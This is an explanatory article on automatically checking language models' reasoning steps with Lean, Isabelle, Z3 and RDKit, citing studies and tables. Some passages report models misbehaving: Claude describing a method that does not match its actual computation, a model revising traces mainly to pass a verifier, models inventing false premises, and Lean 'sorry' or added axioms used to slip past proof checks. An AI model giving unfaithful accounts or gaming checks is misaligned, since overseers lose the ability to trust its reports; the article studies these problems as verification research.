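# Automatic checking of the reasoning steps of language models with proof assistants, chemistry toolkits, type and unit checkers, and simulators

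## What it means to check a reasoning step

A large language model given a problem in mathematics or science usually writes out some working, called a trace, before it gives an answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, divides the trace into steps, which in practice are mostly sentences or lines. A step can contain one claim (a statement that is either true or false), several claims, or none, as when the model writes "let me try another approach".

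Some claims can be checked against fixed rules, such as those of arithmetic, chemical bonding and physical units. A checker is a program that applies such rules to a claim and accepts or rejects it without using a language model. Proof assistants are checkers that accept a mathematical proof only if every inference follows from stated rules. Chemistry toolkits are checkers that store molecules as graphs and compute facts about them. Other checkers compare units or simulate a physical system.

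### Right answers with wrong steps

A model can reach a correct answer through wrong steps, so comparing its final answer with a known one is a weak test of its reasoning. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a collection of model-written solutions to mathematics problems in which annotators marked the errors. Among the solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on the easiest problem set and 51.8% did on the hardest, which is at olympiad level.

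Those figures come from the models of 2024. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from three much newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correct answer was reached in 154 solutions, but 24 of those contained a false step. Eight of the 24 errors were in exploratory reasoning or in a passage that the model later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two broke the argument for the answer. One of these was in a solution to a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The reasoning was that an amplitude, a different quantity, decreases, so the answer given was "down". That answer is correct, but the frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

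*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger figure, but for the share of correct answers that a model reached by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fits. That share ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%, depending on the model. Every step of such a solution can be true. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model estimated the size of the primes, tested the odd numbers in that region and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem is meant to test. A checker would rightly accept every line, since a whole number has only one prime factorization and the match therefore proves the answer correct. The percentages measure whether a model showed the intended skill and are not rates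 of false steps.

Some traces are also bad even though they contain no false claims. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes cases in which the correct result appears without any visible reasoning that leads to it. A program that tests the truth of each claim separately will accept that result.

### The stages of an audit

Auditing a trace requires splitting it into steps, picking out the claims, translating each claim into a form that a checker can read, running the checker, and combining the verdicts. The following example shows how each stage can fail. Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and travels 150 km at 60 km/h, and the question is when it arrives. The trace contains this correct step: "The trip takes 150/60 = 2.5 hours, so the train arrives at 12:10."

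Simple programs split a trace at sentence ends or blank lines. A rule that cuts at every full stop would split "150/60 = 2.5" at the decimal point and leave "150/60 = 2", which is false. A more common problem is that steps vary in size. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that the format of a trace depends heavily on the data used to tune the model, so one model's step may hold a single equation and another's a whole paragraph. Some researchers therefore have a language model split the trace.

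The train step contains at least two claims, that 150/60 is 2.5 and that the train arrives at 12:10. A program that looks only for equals signs finds the division but misses the arrival time, so it would not catch the error if the model had written 11:10. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) instructs a language model to separate steps that contain an objectively checkable claim from steps that contain only plans, opinions, hedges or comments on the working itself. This can find claims in ordinary prose, but the checking then starts with a model that can make mistakes. The train step also depends on a claim that appears nowhere in the trace, that dividing distance by speed is the right calculation here.

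A language model usually does the translation too, which researchers call autoformalization when the target is a formal logic. The model might translate 150/60 as whole-number division, which discards the remainder in many formal and programming languages. The result is then 2 instead of 2.5, and the checker rejects a true claim. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) mentions a simpler failure of this kind, in which a rule can fail to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes". *SymDiag* (2026) presents a system that guards against such errors by encoding every step twice, once from a stricter restatement, and then testing whether an apparent failure comes from the encoding. This should help with slips, but it helps less when both encodings share the same misreading.

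The checker is normally the most dependable part, but it checks only what it receives. If it received only "150/60 = 2.5", it would accept the equation even if the question gave the speed as 50 km/h, not 60. It may also lack rules for clock times, or reach its time limit before it finishes.

A checker that gives a verdict on each step also needs a rule for combining the verdicts into one result. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* documents a commercial service that tests a model's replies against an organization's written rules. The service uses a cautious rule, sorting its findings by severity and reporting the worst. Learned scorers need a different rule because they give each step a probability of being correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies these probabilities. Twenty steps at 0.98 each then give the whole trace a score of about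 0.67, so a long trace can score poorly even when no single step looks suspicious.

With a rule-based checker, the strictest standard is trace soundness. A trace is sound if the checker accepted every claim put to it, but its answer can still be wrong. For example, if only the division in the train step is sent to the checker, the version that ends in the incorrect time of 11:10 also meets the standard.

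### Accepted, rejected, unable to decide

A checker can accept a claim, reject it or be unable to decide. A good deal of confusion about these systems comes from treating an undecided claim as wrong when it may be correct.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. A solver tests whether the statement follows from what the program has already established. In the paper's worked example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the step to check is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The birth year alone does not prove this, so a language model generates a missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. With that premise, the solver accepts the step.

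Feng and colleagues add that the claim "Charlie is at most 15" would come out as a contradiction, but this does not follow from their example. The premise only limits Charlie's age to 18 or less, which allows an age of 15 or less, so the solver can neither prove nor refute the claim. The proper verdict is "unable to decide", even though any human reader would see that the claim is false. To reject it, the program would need another premise that sets a lower limit above 15.

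The program's other outcomes fit the same scheme. A step that contradicts what came before is rejected, while a step for which the program finds no sufficient premise, or no translation, remains undecided. Feng and colleagues let a trace pass only if every step follows, and few traces do:

| Questions | Traces that pass | Correct answers, all traces | Correct answers, passing traces |
|---|---|---|---|
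| Small logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% |

These figures imply that on the tax questions, about 79% of the traces that did not pass still had the correct answer, which is almost the rate for all traces. Not passing therefore gave almost no information about whether the answer was correct. It gave more on the logic puzzles, where about 61% of the traces that did not pass had the correct answer.

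AWS documents seven result types for its service, and they reduce to the same three verdicts. VALID is an acceptance, INVALID is a rejection, and the other five fall under the third verdict. Those five cover conflicting premises, translations that disagree, input that is too complex, text with no translation, and claims whose truth depends on missing facts. Even VALID applies only to the parts of the text that the service translated. In AWS's example, someone writes that they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake, the claim may well be judged VALID.

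### Coverage and the two kinds of error

Coverage is the share of items that the checker either accepts or rejects. The items may be claims, steps or answers, and readers need to know which were counted to interpret the figure. A false acceptance occurs when the checker accepts a wrong claim, and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. The checker itself rarely errs, so most errors of both kinds come from the earlier stages.

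Take an invented example of ten traces with ten claims each, of which 90 claims are correct and 10 are wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Unable to decide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 51 | 3 | 36 | 90 |
| Wrong claims | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| All claims | 52 | 8 | 40 | 100 |

Coverage is 60% of claims. If the undecided claims are spread evenly, four to a trace, no trace has a verdict on every claim. Among the claims with a verdict, the checker accepts 1 of the 6 wrong claims, a false acceptance rate of 17%, and rejects 3 of the 54 correct claims, a false rejection rate of about 6%. Because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones, even this low false rejection rate means that 3 of the 8 rejections are mistakes. Neither rate includes the four wrong claims that were left undecided.

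A designer can trade coverage for accuracy. The AWS service, for example, has several language models translate the same text independently and sets a threshold for how many must agree. A higher threshold produces fewer but more accurate definite findings.

Whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm depends on how the verifier is used. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verify to Amplify* that false acceptances, which they call soundness errors, are usually worse than false rejections, which they call completeness errors, when a verifier guides a model as it writes. The model builds on a wrong step that has passed, but it can try again after a false rejection. They also prove that for some classes of verifier, allowing one more false acceptance can remove an arbitrarily large number of false rejections. False rejections matter more if a person has to investigate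 every rejection by hand.

All these rates depend on knowing which claims are wrong, and experts often disagree about that. Yeadon and colleagues marked the earliest step that commits to a false claim as the error. They did not count trying an approach and dropping it, or leaving out a proof. Physicists labeled the traces, and language models produced a separate set of labels by debating them. The two sets agreed on whether a trace contained an error in 79.3% of cases. When both sets marked a faulty step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time.

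### Validity, correctness and faithfulness

A checker tests whether a reasoning step is valid. This is separate from whether the answer is correct and whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish these three properties in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. They recommend mechanical checks for validity where such checks exist, and grading by a model or person against a rubric as a weaker fallback.

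The literature uses "valid" and "faithful" inconsistently. Lee and Hockenmaier found that in work on factual questions, "valid" tends to mean that a step follows from earlier ones, or at least does not contradict them, while in mathematics it tends to mean that the calculation is right. The double use of "faithful" is even more confusing. Many authors apply it to text that is consistent with the question and the preceding steps, which is close to validity and unrelated to the model's internal computation.

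A model can give a correct answer and valid steps that do not describe how it reached the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how the company's model Claude added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the result, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A checker would accept every line of this explanation, because the answer is correct and the method is valid, but the explanation does not match the computation. Claude gave it after the answer, so it is not a trace in the strict sense, though a checker would treat the same lines in a trace no differently. The violin trace, by contrast, has a correct answer and an invalid step. A trace can also be faithful and invalid, if the model relies on a false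 step that it writes down.

### From human labels to symbolic checkers

The first work on supervising reasoning steps relied on human annotators. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding a model for its final answers with giving feedback on individual steps, called process supervision. They used people because they lacked "reliable programmatic means" of judging a step. In their best system, 3.4% of correct answers were reached through a wrong step, down from 14.0% in the best earlier result. Models trained directly on final-answer correctness got no lower than 12.4%. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released 800,000 human labels marking steps as positive, negative or neutral, and still saw "no simple way to automate process supervision".

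Human labels are expensive, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the difficulty of scaling expert annotation as a reason to replace them. In many of the automatic schemes that Venktesh V and colleagues survey, a step counts as correct if a model that continues from it reaches the right answer within a fixed number of attempts. The resulting learned scorers supply a process reward, a training signal for individual steps. But these labels only record whether the model can still reach the right answer, which it may do even after a false step. The survey also lists symbolic methods, the earliest from 2023, that use programs, logic or formal verification tools to judge the steps.

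Researchers differ on how best to check a model's reasoning steps. One approach is to translate every step into a formal language and give it to a proof assistant or a logic solver. In chemistry, some researchers have the model state its claims in a notation such as SMILES, which represents a molecule as a line of text, so that a toolkit can test them directly. A more modest proposal is to check only types and units. Every correct claim passes this check, but so do some wrong ones. Where a step reports a calculation or a physical prediction, an algebra system or a simulator can redo the work and compare the results. Other researchers consider fixed rules too narrow for most of what models write, and rely on language models to judge whether a step is correct, or on a vote among several attempts at the same problem.

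## Translating each step for a proof assistant or logic solver

Under the strictest standard for auditing a trace, a step counts as verified only when a formal proof of it exists. The usual tool is Lean, a proof assistant in which mathematicians and language models write proofs as code. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied Lean to individual steps of model-written mathematics, and took its motto from a Lean textbook: "the gold standard for supporting a mathematical claim is to provide a proof".

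### The case for requiring a proof

A learned scorer or a model judge may well rate a step correctly, but nobody can inspect the grounds for a score of 0.87. Anyone can run a formal proof through a checker again, and the proof's value doesn't depend on who wrote it. If a language model writes fifteen useless proofs of a step and then a valid one, the checker rejects the fifteen and the sixteenth still proves the step. An auditor has to trust the checker, which is a fairly small program with fixed rules, but doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

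A proof also covers every case. Liu and colleagues' system translated one step that relies on the rule that a whole number is divisible by three if its digits add up to a multiple of three. A calculator can confirm the rule for each number tested, but only a proof rules out exceptions among the rest.

Human reviewers can take months to find a serious error. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, several mathematicians had checked it intensively for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

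Models now produce mathematics much faster than people can review it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers, all without Lean code. This is only weak support for the strict standard, because about 55% of the papers had no Lean code and all three retracted papers could easily have come from that group by chance.

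### How Lean and a logic solver reach a verdict

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. In programming, a type check stops a word from being passed to a function that takes a number. In Lean, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. If someone applies this function to something that isn't a proof of A, the argument has a gap, and Lean rejects it with a type error.

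Lean's kernel makes this comparison. It works out the type of the proof object from a short list of rules and tests whether that type matches the statement. People rarely write the object by hand. Instead, they write tactics, which are commands such as "simify this" or "solve these linear equations" that build the object. Even a long tactic full of bugs poses little danger, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. The same applies to a language model that writes tactics.

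An author can get around this protection by using Lean's keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof and lets the rest of the code compile with a warning, or by adding an axiom that asserts the conclusion. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so an auditor can catch both tricks by checking that the list contains nothing beyond the three standard axioms. Xena warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and adds that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers. The post also mentions a past soundness bug, a fault that could let Lean accept a proof of something false.

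A logic solver instead takes a set of statements and searches for values that make them all true at once. *SymDiag* describes how this can test a reasoning step. To check whether a claim follows from some premises, the program gives the solver the premises and the negation of the claim. If no values satisfy the whole set, the claim must be true whenever the premises are. Any values that do satisfy it form a counterexample.

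Suppose the premises are that *n* is a whole number and *n* > 3, and the step to check is *n* ≥ 4. The solver searches for a whole number above 3 and below 4 and finds none, so the step passes. If the translator had declared *n* as a real number, the solver could have returned 3.5 as a counterexample.

A counterexample of this kind shows only that the claim doesn't follow. To find out whether the claim contradicts the premises, the program submits the premises with the claim itself. The claim *n* ≤ 2 fails this test, so the program rejects it. The claim *n* ≥ 10 remains undecided, because *n* could be 5 or 12. Contradictory premises make every claim "follow", because no values satisfy them, so *SymDiag* separately tests whether the premises are consistent.

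A logic solver can confirm or refute a claim without being given a proof. But it works well only on restricted kinds of statements, such as linear equations and simple logical rules, and may run out of time on others. The proof assistant Lean can express far more of mathematics, but a person or a model has to find the proof. Systems that audit reasoning traces usually use a language model for this.

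### One step from English to a proof

Liu and colleagues give the example of a shirt on sale for $14.40, which is 60% off the original price. The task is to find the original price, and the trace includes the step "So, the original price of the shirt was $36."

Their system sends the question and the working to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, which writes a Lean statement. With the variable names shortened, it looks like this:

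```
theorem test (s p : ℝ)
    (h₀ : s = 14.40)
    (h₁ : s = 0.4 * p) :
    p = 36 := by sorry
```

The first line declares the sale price *s* and the original price *p* as real numbers. The lines labeled h₀ and h₁ are premises, and *p* = 36 is the claim. The English sentence contains neither premise, so the model had to take h₀ from the question and work out h₁ from the fact that 60% off leaves 40% of the price. Lean then confirms that the statement is well formed, but this doesn't show whether it is true.

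Next, a second model trained to write Lean proofs replaces `sorry` with three tactics:

```
  rw [h₀] at h₁
  ring_nf at h₁
  linarith
```

The first tactic replaces *s* with 14.40 in the second premise, which gives 14.40 = 0.4 × *p*. The second simplifies the arithmetic. The third searches for a combination of the known equations that yields the claim, and here it only needs to multiply both sides by 2.5. The kernel checks the resulting proof object and accepts it.

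Suppose the trace had treated $14.40 as 60% of the original price and arrived at $24. With the same premises, the claim would be *p* = 24, which is false, so no proof exists. The second model would stop after sixteen failed attempts, just as it would on a true claim that was too hard for it to prove. Lean's rejection of all sixteen proofs therefore doesn't show whether the claim is true or false. To refute the claim, the system would need a proof that *p* is not 24. Such a proof would be easy to find here, but Liu and colleagues' system doesn't look for one.

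### Why an unproved step may still be correct

Their system assigns each step one of four states, none of which is a rejection: the step needs no verification because it only repeats or summarizes, the system failed to formalize it, the prover proved the formalized statement, or the prover did not prove it.

Liu and colleagues ran the system on traces that Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, wrote for 500 competition problems. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 became valid Lean statements, which is 70.6%, although the paper reports 72.2%. The prover succeeded on 25,017 of the statements, or 81.2%. Its success rate was about 82% in algebra and number theory and 72.3% in geometry, which supplied only 873 of the statements. The system therefore reached a verdict on 57% of all steps, and every verdict was an acceptance.

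This leaves 5,792 statements without a proof. Some come from false steps. Others are false because the translator made a mistake in translating a correct step. For example, a model may correctly conclude from *x*² = 9 that a square's side length *x* is 3. If the translator leaves out the premise that *x* is positive, the Lean statement is false, because *x* could be −3. Still others are true, but the prover isn't good enough to prove them.

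The state of a step is therefore a weak signal of whether its trace reaches the correct answer. Of the proved steps, 56.7% belonged to traces that did, compared with 40.4% of the unproved steps. Rejecting every trace with an unproved step would discard a lot of correct work, so Liu and colleagues train a very small neural network to turn the sequence of states into one score for the trace. They combine this score with that of a process reward model, a learned scorer that rates individual steps, to pick the best of five attempts at a problem.

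The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers on 500 competition problems. "Two learned scorers" is the best result from combining two scorers without formal proofs. The last column shows how often at least one of the five attempts was correct.

| Model that wrote the traces | Single attempt | Best learned scorer | Two learned scorers | With Lean proofs | Any of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
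| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 58.1% | 59.6% | 60.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1% | 34.7% | 35.6% | 36.3% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 80.4% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 40.8% | 49.7% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 62.6% |

Adding Lean proofs improved on the best single scorer by 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. Much of that gain seems to come from combining two scores of any kind. Compared with combining two learned scorers, adding Lean proofs gives Llama 3.1 an advantage of 0.4 points, about two problems out of 500. The benefit is clearly larger only for DeepSeek-Math.

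The proofs are also expensive. The system averaged 1.02 translation attempts and 6.97 proof attempts per step. Liu and colleagues estimate that it needs four to eight times as many model queries as a process reward model, and they concede that in some cases spending the same money on more attempts and a cheaper scorer would work about as well. The stronger argument for their method is that it produced 25,017 proofs that people can inspect.

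### Sentences that have no formal statement

*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower pass rates with Isabelle, another proof assistant. The system tries to prove each sentence of a solution as a small theorem and adds proved sentences to the facts available for the next one. A user can put a failed sentence on hold and continue as if it were true.

They tested it on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with reference solutions of four or five steps. With one attempt per step, 6.1% of the solutions passed in full, compared with 5.3% when the same model translated each solution as a whole. With up to ten attempts per step, 27.9% passed, but the system still verified none of the steps in 50.5% of the solutions.

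Hu and colleagues describe the reference solutions as correct, so these failures are almost no evidence of errors in the reasoning. The tools were weak, since the translator was a model with only 8 billion parameters and Isabelle had only its basic library. The pass rate also depends on whether steps or whole solutions are counted. If a prover succeeds on 81.2% of steps, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and the failures are independent, only about 35% of five-step solutions will pass in full.

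Hu and colleagues mainly blame the sentences themselves. They found that many steps can't be formalized into anything provable. One textbook-style solution includes the remark "Make sure you see why this is the case", which makes no claim. Another sentence, "This is the set of solutions to our original congruence", makes a claim, but the claim depends on what "this" refers to. The order of sentences can also cause problems. The same solution uses the fact that 7 has an inverse modulo 50 but gives the reason only in the next sentence, after the system has tried to prove the step that needs it.

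To measure the effect, they edited 100 number theory solutions by hand, removing sentences of this kind and putting reasons before the steps that use them. The share that passed in full rose from 6% to 12%. Editing is a reasonable way to help an author who wants a formal proof, but it is less satisfactory for an audit, because the checker no longer tests the text the model wrote.

### Steps that rest on unstated premises

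Outside mathematics, a step often relies on facts that appear neither in the trace nor in any formal library. VeriCoT, Feng and colleagues' system from the previous section, has a language model supply the missing premises. If the model lacks a symbol it needs to translate a step, such as one for a person's age in a given year, it defines the symbol and tries again, for up to three rounds.

The system keeps a growing list of established statements. The solver, Z3, first tests whether the list contradicts the new step. If it does, the system leaves the step off the list. Otherwise, Z3 tests whether the step follows from the list. If it doesn't, the language model proposes premises taken from the question, a source document or common sense, and Z3 discards any that conflict with the list. If the remaining premises are enough to prove the step, the system adds them to the list along with the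 step. Otherwise, it marks the step ungrounded.

In one of their examples, the question is whether a child qualifies for a benefit. One step in the trace is that a child aged 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. Nothing on the list supports this, so the model searches the source document and finds a rule for children under 21 who live with a parent. Anyone 18 or younger is also under 21, so the solver accepts the step. Without such a rule, the step would be ungrounded, which was the most common failure in their tests.

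Removing the search for premises eliminates most of the passes. Feng and colleagues also gave the checker's findings back to the model and asked it to revise its trace.

| Questions | Traces that pass, no premise search | Traces that pass, full system | Traces that pass, after revision | Correct answers before revision | Correct answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small logic puzzles | 3.3% | 45.2% | 60.1% | 75.8% | 74.1% |
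| Biomedical questions | 2.9% | 25.3% | 33.4% | 81.4% | 82.0% |
| Tax law | 0.6% | 15.2% | 25.2% | 80.0% | 81.4% |

Revision made many more traces pass but hardly changed the share of correct answers. The model seems mainly to have become better at writing traces the system could verify.

A premise search also weakens the meaning of a pass. A model that has to justify a false step may invent a false premise to support it, and the solver will accept that premise as long as it doesn't conflict with the list. Feng and colleagues give "the sky is purple" as an example of a premise that logic alone wouldn't exclude. A second language model can review the premises, and on the tax questions it judged 83.9% of the common-sense premises acceptable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the system proves only that the translated steps follow from the premises it found. This still helps readers, who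 can check a short list of premises and reject the bad ones, but it falls short of the strict view's standard.

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the translation by having the model state one claim at a time in a fixed format, such as "Alice, pet, Cat". The program is for logic puzzles in which each person has a different pet, drink or job. It keeps a table of the values still possible for each person, crosses out those that a new claim excludes, and rejects any claim that would leave someone with no possible value. This tests only whether a claim is consistent with earlier ones, so the program would accept a consistent claim even if no clue supported it.

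With the program's help, the model solved 28 of 35 small puzzles from a published collection. It solved 34 when the program also pointed out which entry in the table had the fewest possibilities left. A smaller test tried each kind of help separately on six puzzles, with three runs of each. The model solved every puzzle with hints alone and succeeded in 72% of runs with checking alone. It rarely contradicted itself in these runs but often got stuck, so most of the improvement came from the hints rather than from catching errors. Usmanova and colleagues also report that the unaided model solved none of the 35 puzzles. This seems implausibly low for such small puzzles, and they acknowledge that a parser fault affected similar zero scores in another comparison.

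*SymDiag* applies the full entailment test to a wider range of questions, from competition mathematics to law school admission problems. On 240 hand-checked traces, it reached an F1 score of 70.7 out of 100 at telling sound traces from flawed ones. F1 falls both when a system misses flaws and when it raises false alarms. Removing the solver's tests of individual steps lowered the score more than removing any other component, which suggests that the solver contributes something beyond the language model. But traces with wrong answers count as flawed even if nobody located a faulty step, so the score partly measures whether the system can spot wrong answers.

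### How often provers can prove a true step

An unproved step is weak evidence of an error, partly because the prover may have failed on a true statement. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) provides data for estimating how often this happens. It breaks the published solutions to 3,015 exercises from a well-known textbook on mathematical analysis into 26,116 "gaps". Each gap consists of a claim from a solution and the assumptions available at that point, including the results of earlier steps. In analysis, such steps often depend on unstated conditions, such as a denominator being nonzero or a series converging.

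Lean's standard tactics together closed 11.20% of the gaps. The best of three models trained specifically to write Lean proofs closed 35.39% within eight attempts. On a balanced sample of 280 gaps, the general-purpose models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each closed 87.86%, while no specialized prover closed more than 40%.

Lean has accepted a reference proof for every gap, so all 26,116 statements are provable. An auditor that treated unproved steps as wrong would falsely reject about 12% of the true steps in the sample if it used the best models, and about 65% of the steps in the full set if it used the best specialized prover.

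Xie and colleagues also gave the models the complete exercises from which the 280 gaps came. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 21.43% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 proved 13.93%. These rates are much lower than those for single gaps because the models had to find the intermediate steps themselves. An auditor's task is easier because the steps are already in the trace. But a typical exercise has seven or more gaps, and verifying the whole solution requires a proof of each. With an 88% success rate per gap and an average of 8.66 gaps, only about a third of correct solutions would pass in full if failures were independent.

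Even this estimate is optimistic for raw traces, because the models received gaps that were already formalized. Xie and colleagues note that their test doesn't measure translation or the detection of invalid steps. An audit of a raw trace starts with ordinary sentences, some of them false, so translation errors add to the prover's failures.

### Whole proofs formalized in 2026

In autumn 2026, two companies published computer-checked versions of some of the hardest proofs in mathematics. Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument and wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of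 the project and stopped coordinating effectively. The team then switched to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which.

The result passes the tests for hidden assumptions described above. It relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads a community project to formalize the same theorem, said the proof makes no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics.

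The second project was even larger. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean.

This work exposed errors that people had missed for decades. The Chinese technology site Huxiu counts 34 major logical discrepancies (*AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩*, 2026). The most serious was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. The group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample to a key claim in that proof. Cook points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem itself is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe how they proved it by another route in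 *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

These projects are strong evidence that models can formalize difficult mathematics, but success on published proofs may not carry over to raw traces. In the Fermat project, only one statement had to be exactly right, the theorem itself. Anthropic reports that humans wrote that line and no other Lean, while the agents wrote all the intermediate statements and checked one another's. An intermediate statement that misread the published argument did no harm if it was true and helped prove the theorem. In an audit, each formal statement has to match a particular sentence of the trace, and no library has an official version to compare it with.

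A formalizer can also repair the argument. Cureton and colleagues worked around the faulty passage, which was the right choice for proving the classification. If an auditing system did the same with a trace, it would produce a valid proof of the answer but could hide the error the auditor wanted to find. The system would need to report each departure from the text, as Axiom's team did by publishing a list of errata.

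Traces are also rougher source material than published proofs. A trace may contain abandoned attempts, guesses and claims withdrawn a few lines later, whereas authors, referees and later readers have removed dead ends from published proofs and fixed their definitions. Hu and colleagues' system had trouble even with tidy reference solutions, though its models were much weaker than those of 2026.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. The Fermat proof took about six billion tokens of model output, which may be reasonable for a famous theorem but not for routine checks of a model's reasoning. A formalization also needs definitions to build on. Before the autumn projects, a researcher at the company Math, Inc. told Scientific American that many areas of mathematics still lacked the building blocks in Lean. The new code will fill some of these gaps, but a trace about a drug's side effects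 or a chemical reaction also relies on facts about the world, which Lean can't derive from the axioms of mathematics.

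## Having the model state its chemistry in a form a toolkit can check

A program that turns a model's prose into formal logic can drop a premise or misread a word, so a check may fail because of a translation error. If the model writes its claims in a notation the checker can read, this translation is unnecessary. Chemistry suits this approach because chemists have a standard text notation for molecules, and free software can read it and test many claims about a molecule's structure.

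### The case for changing the trace

Ordinary chemistry traces are hard to audit. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Answers to States* that a fluent explanation may mix correct chemistry with unsupported speculation. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) found traces that describe parts the molecule doesn't have, even where the final answer is correct.

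A fixed format leaves less room for translation errors. The model has to write down which molecule, atom or group it means, so if the wrong one appears, the error is in the model's trace and was not introduced by a translator. Each step also has a name, so an auditor can see which operation went wrong.

A toolkit can often refute a false claim about a molecule's structure, whereas a theorem prover that finds no proof leaves the claim undecided. A molecule has a limited number of atoms, so the toolkit can check all of them, and if it finds no nitrogen, the claim that the molecule contains nitrogen is false. The search takes a fraction of a second and needs no further calls to a language model.

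The format may also improve the answers. Guo and colleagues compared prompting the model DeepSeek-V3.2 directly with having it fill in a template of named steps. With the template, the model got slightly worse at counting rings, but its accuracy at telling whether two strings describe the same molecule rose from 63.7% to 86.3%, and its average success rate at improving a molecule's properties rose from 15.9% to 31.5%.

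The price is that the checks cover only what the model puts into the format. Any explanation it writes alongside goes unread.

### Molecules as graphs, strings and search patterns

A chemistry toolkit stores a molecule as a graph, with atoms as the nodes and bonds as the edges. SMILES writes this graph as a line of text. The string for aspirin is:

```
CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O
```

Each letter stands for an atom, and the notation mostly omits hydrogen. An equals sign marks a double bond, and parentheses enclose a side branch. The two 1s mark atoms that bond to each other to close a ring. Lowercase letters mark atoms in an aromatic ring, here the six-carbon benzene ring. Two groups are attached to neighboring carbons of that ring, and one comes before the ring in the string and the other after it.

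RDKit, a free toolkit, turns such a string into a molecule object, or returns nothing if the conversion fails, for example because a carbon has five bonds. The same molecule can be written as many strings, and `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O` is also aspirin, written from the other end. To compare molecules, a toolkit converts each string to canonical SMILES, the one spelling that toolkit uses for a given molecule.

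Chemists describe much of a molecule's behavior in terms of functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms such as esters, amides and carboxylic acids. A toolkit finds them with SMARTS, a pattern language that the Schwaller Group, in a tutorial, compares to the search patterns programmers use on text. Suppose a trace makes four claims about aspirin:

| Claim | Pattern | Matches | Verdict |
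|---|---|---|---|
| It has nine carbon atoms | `[#6]` | 9 | Accepted |
| It contains an ester | `[#6][CX3](=O)[OX2H0][#6]` | 1 | Accepted |
| It contains a carboxylic acid | `[CX3](=O)[OX2H1]` | 1 | Accepted |
| It contains an amide | `[NX3][CX3]=O` | 0 | Rejected |

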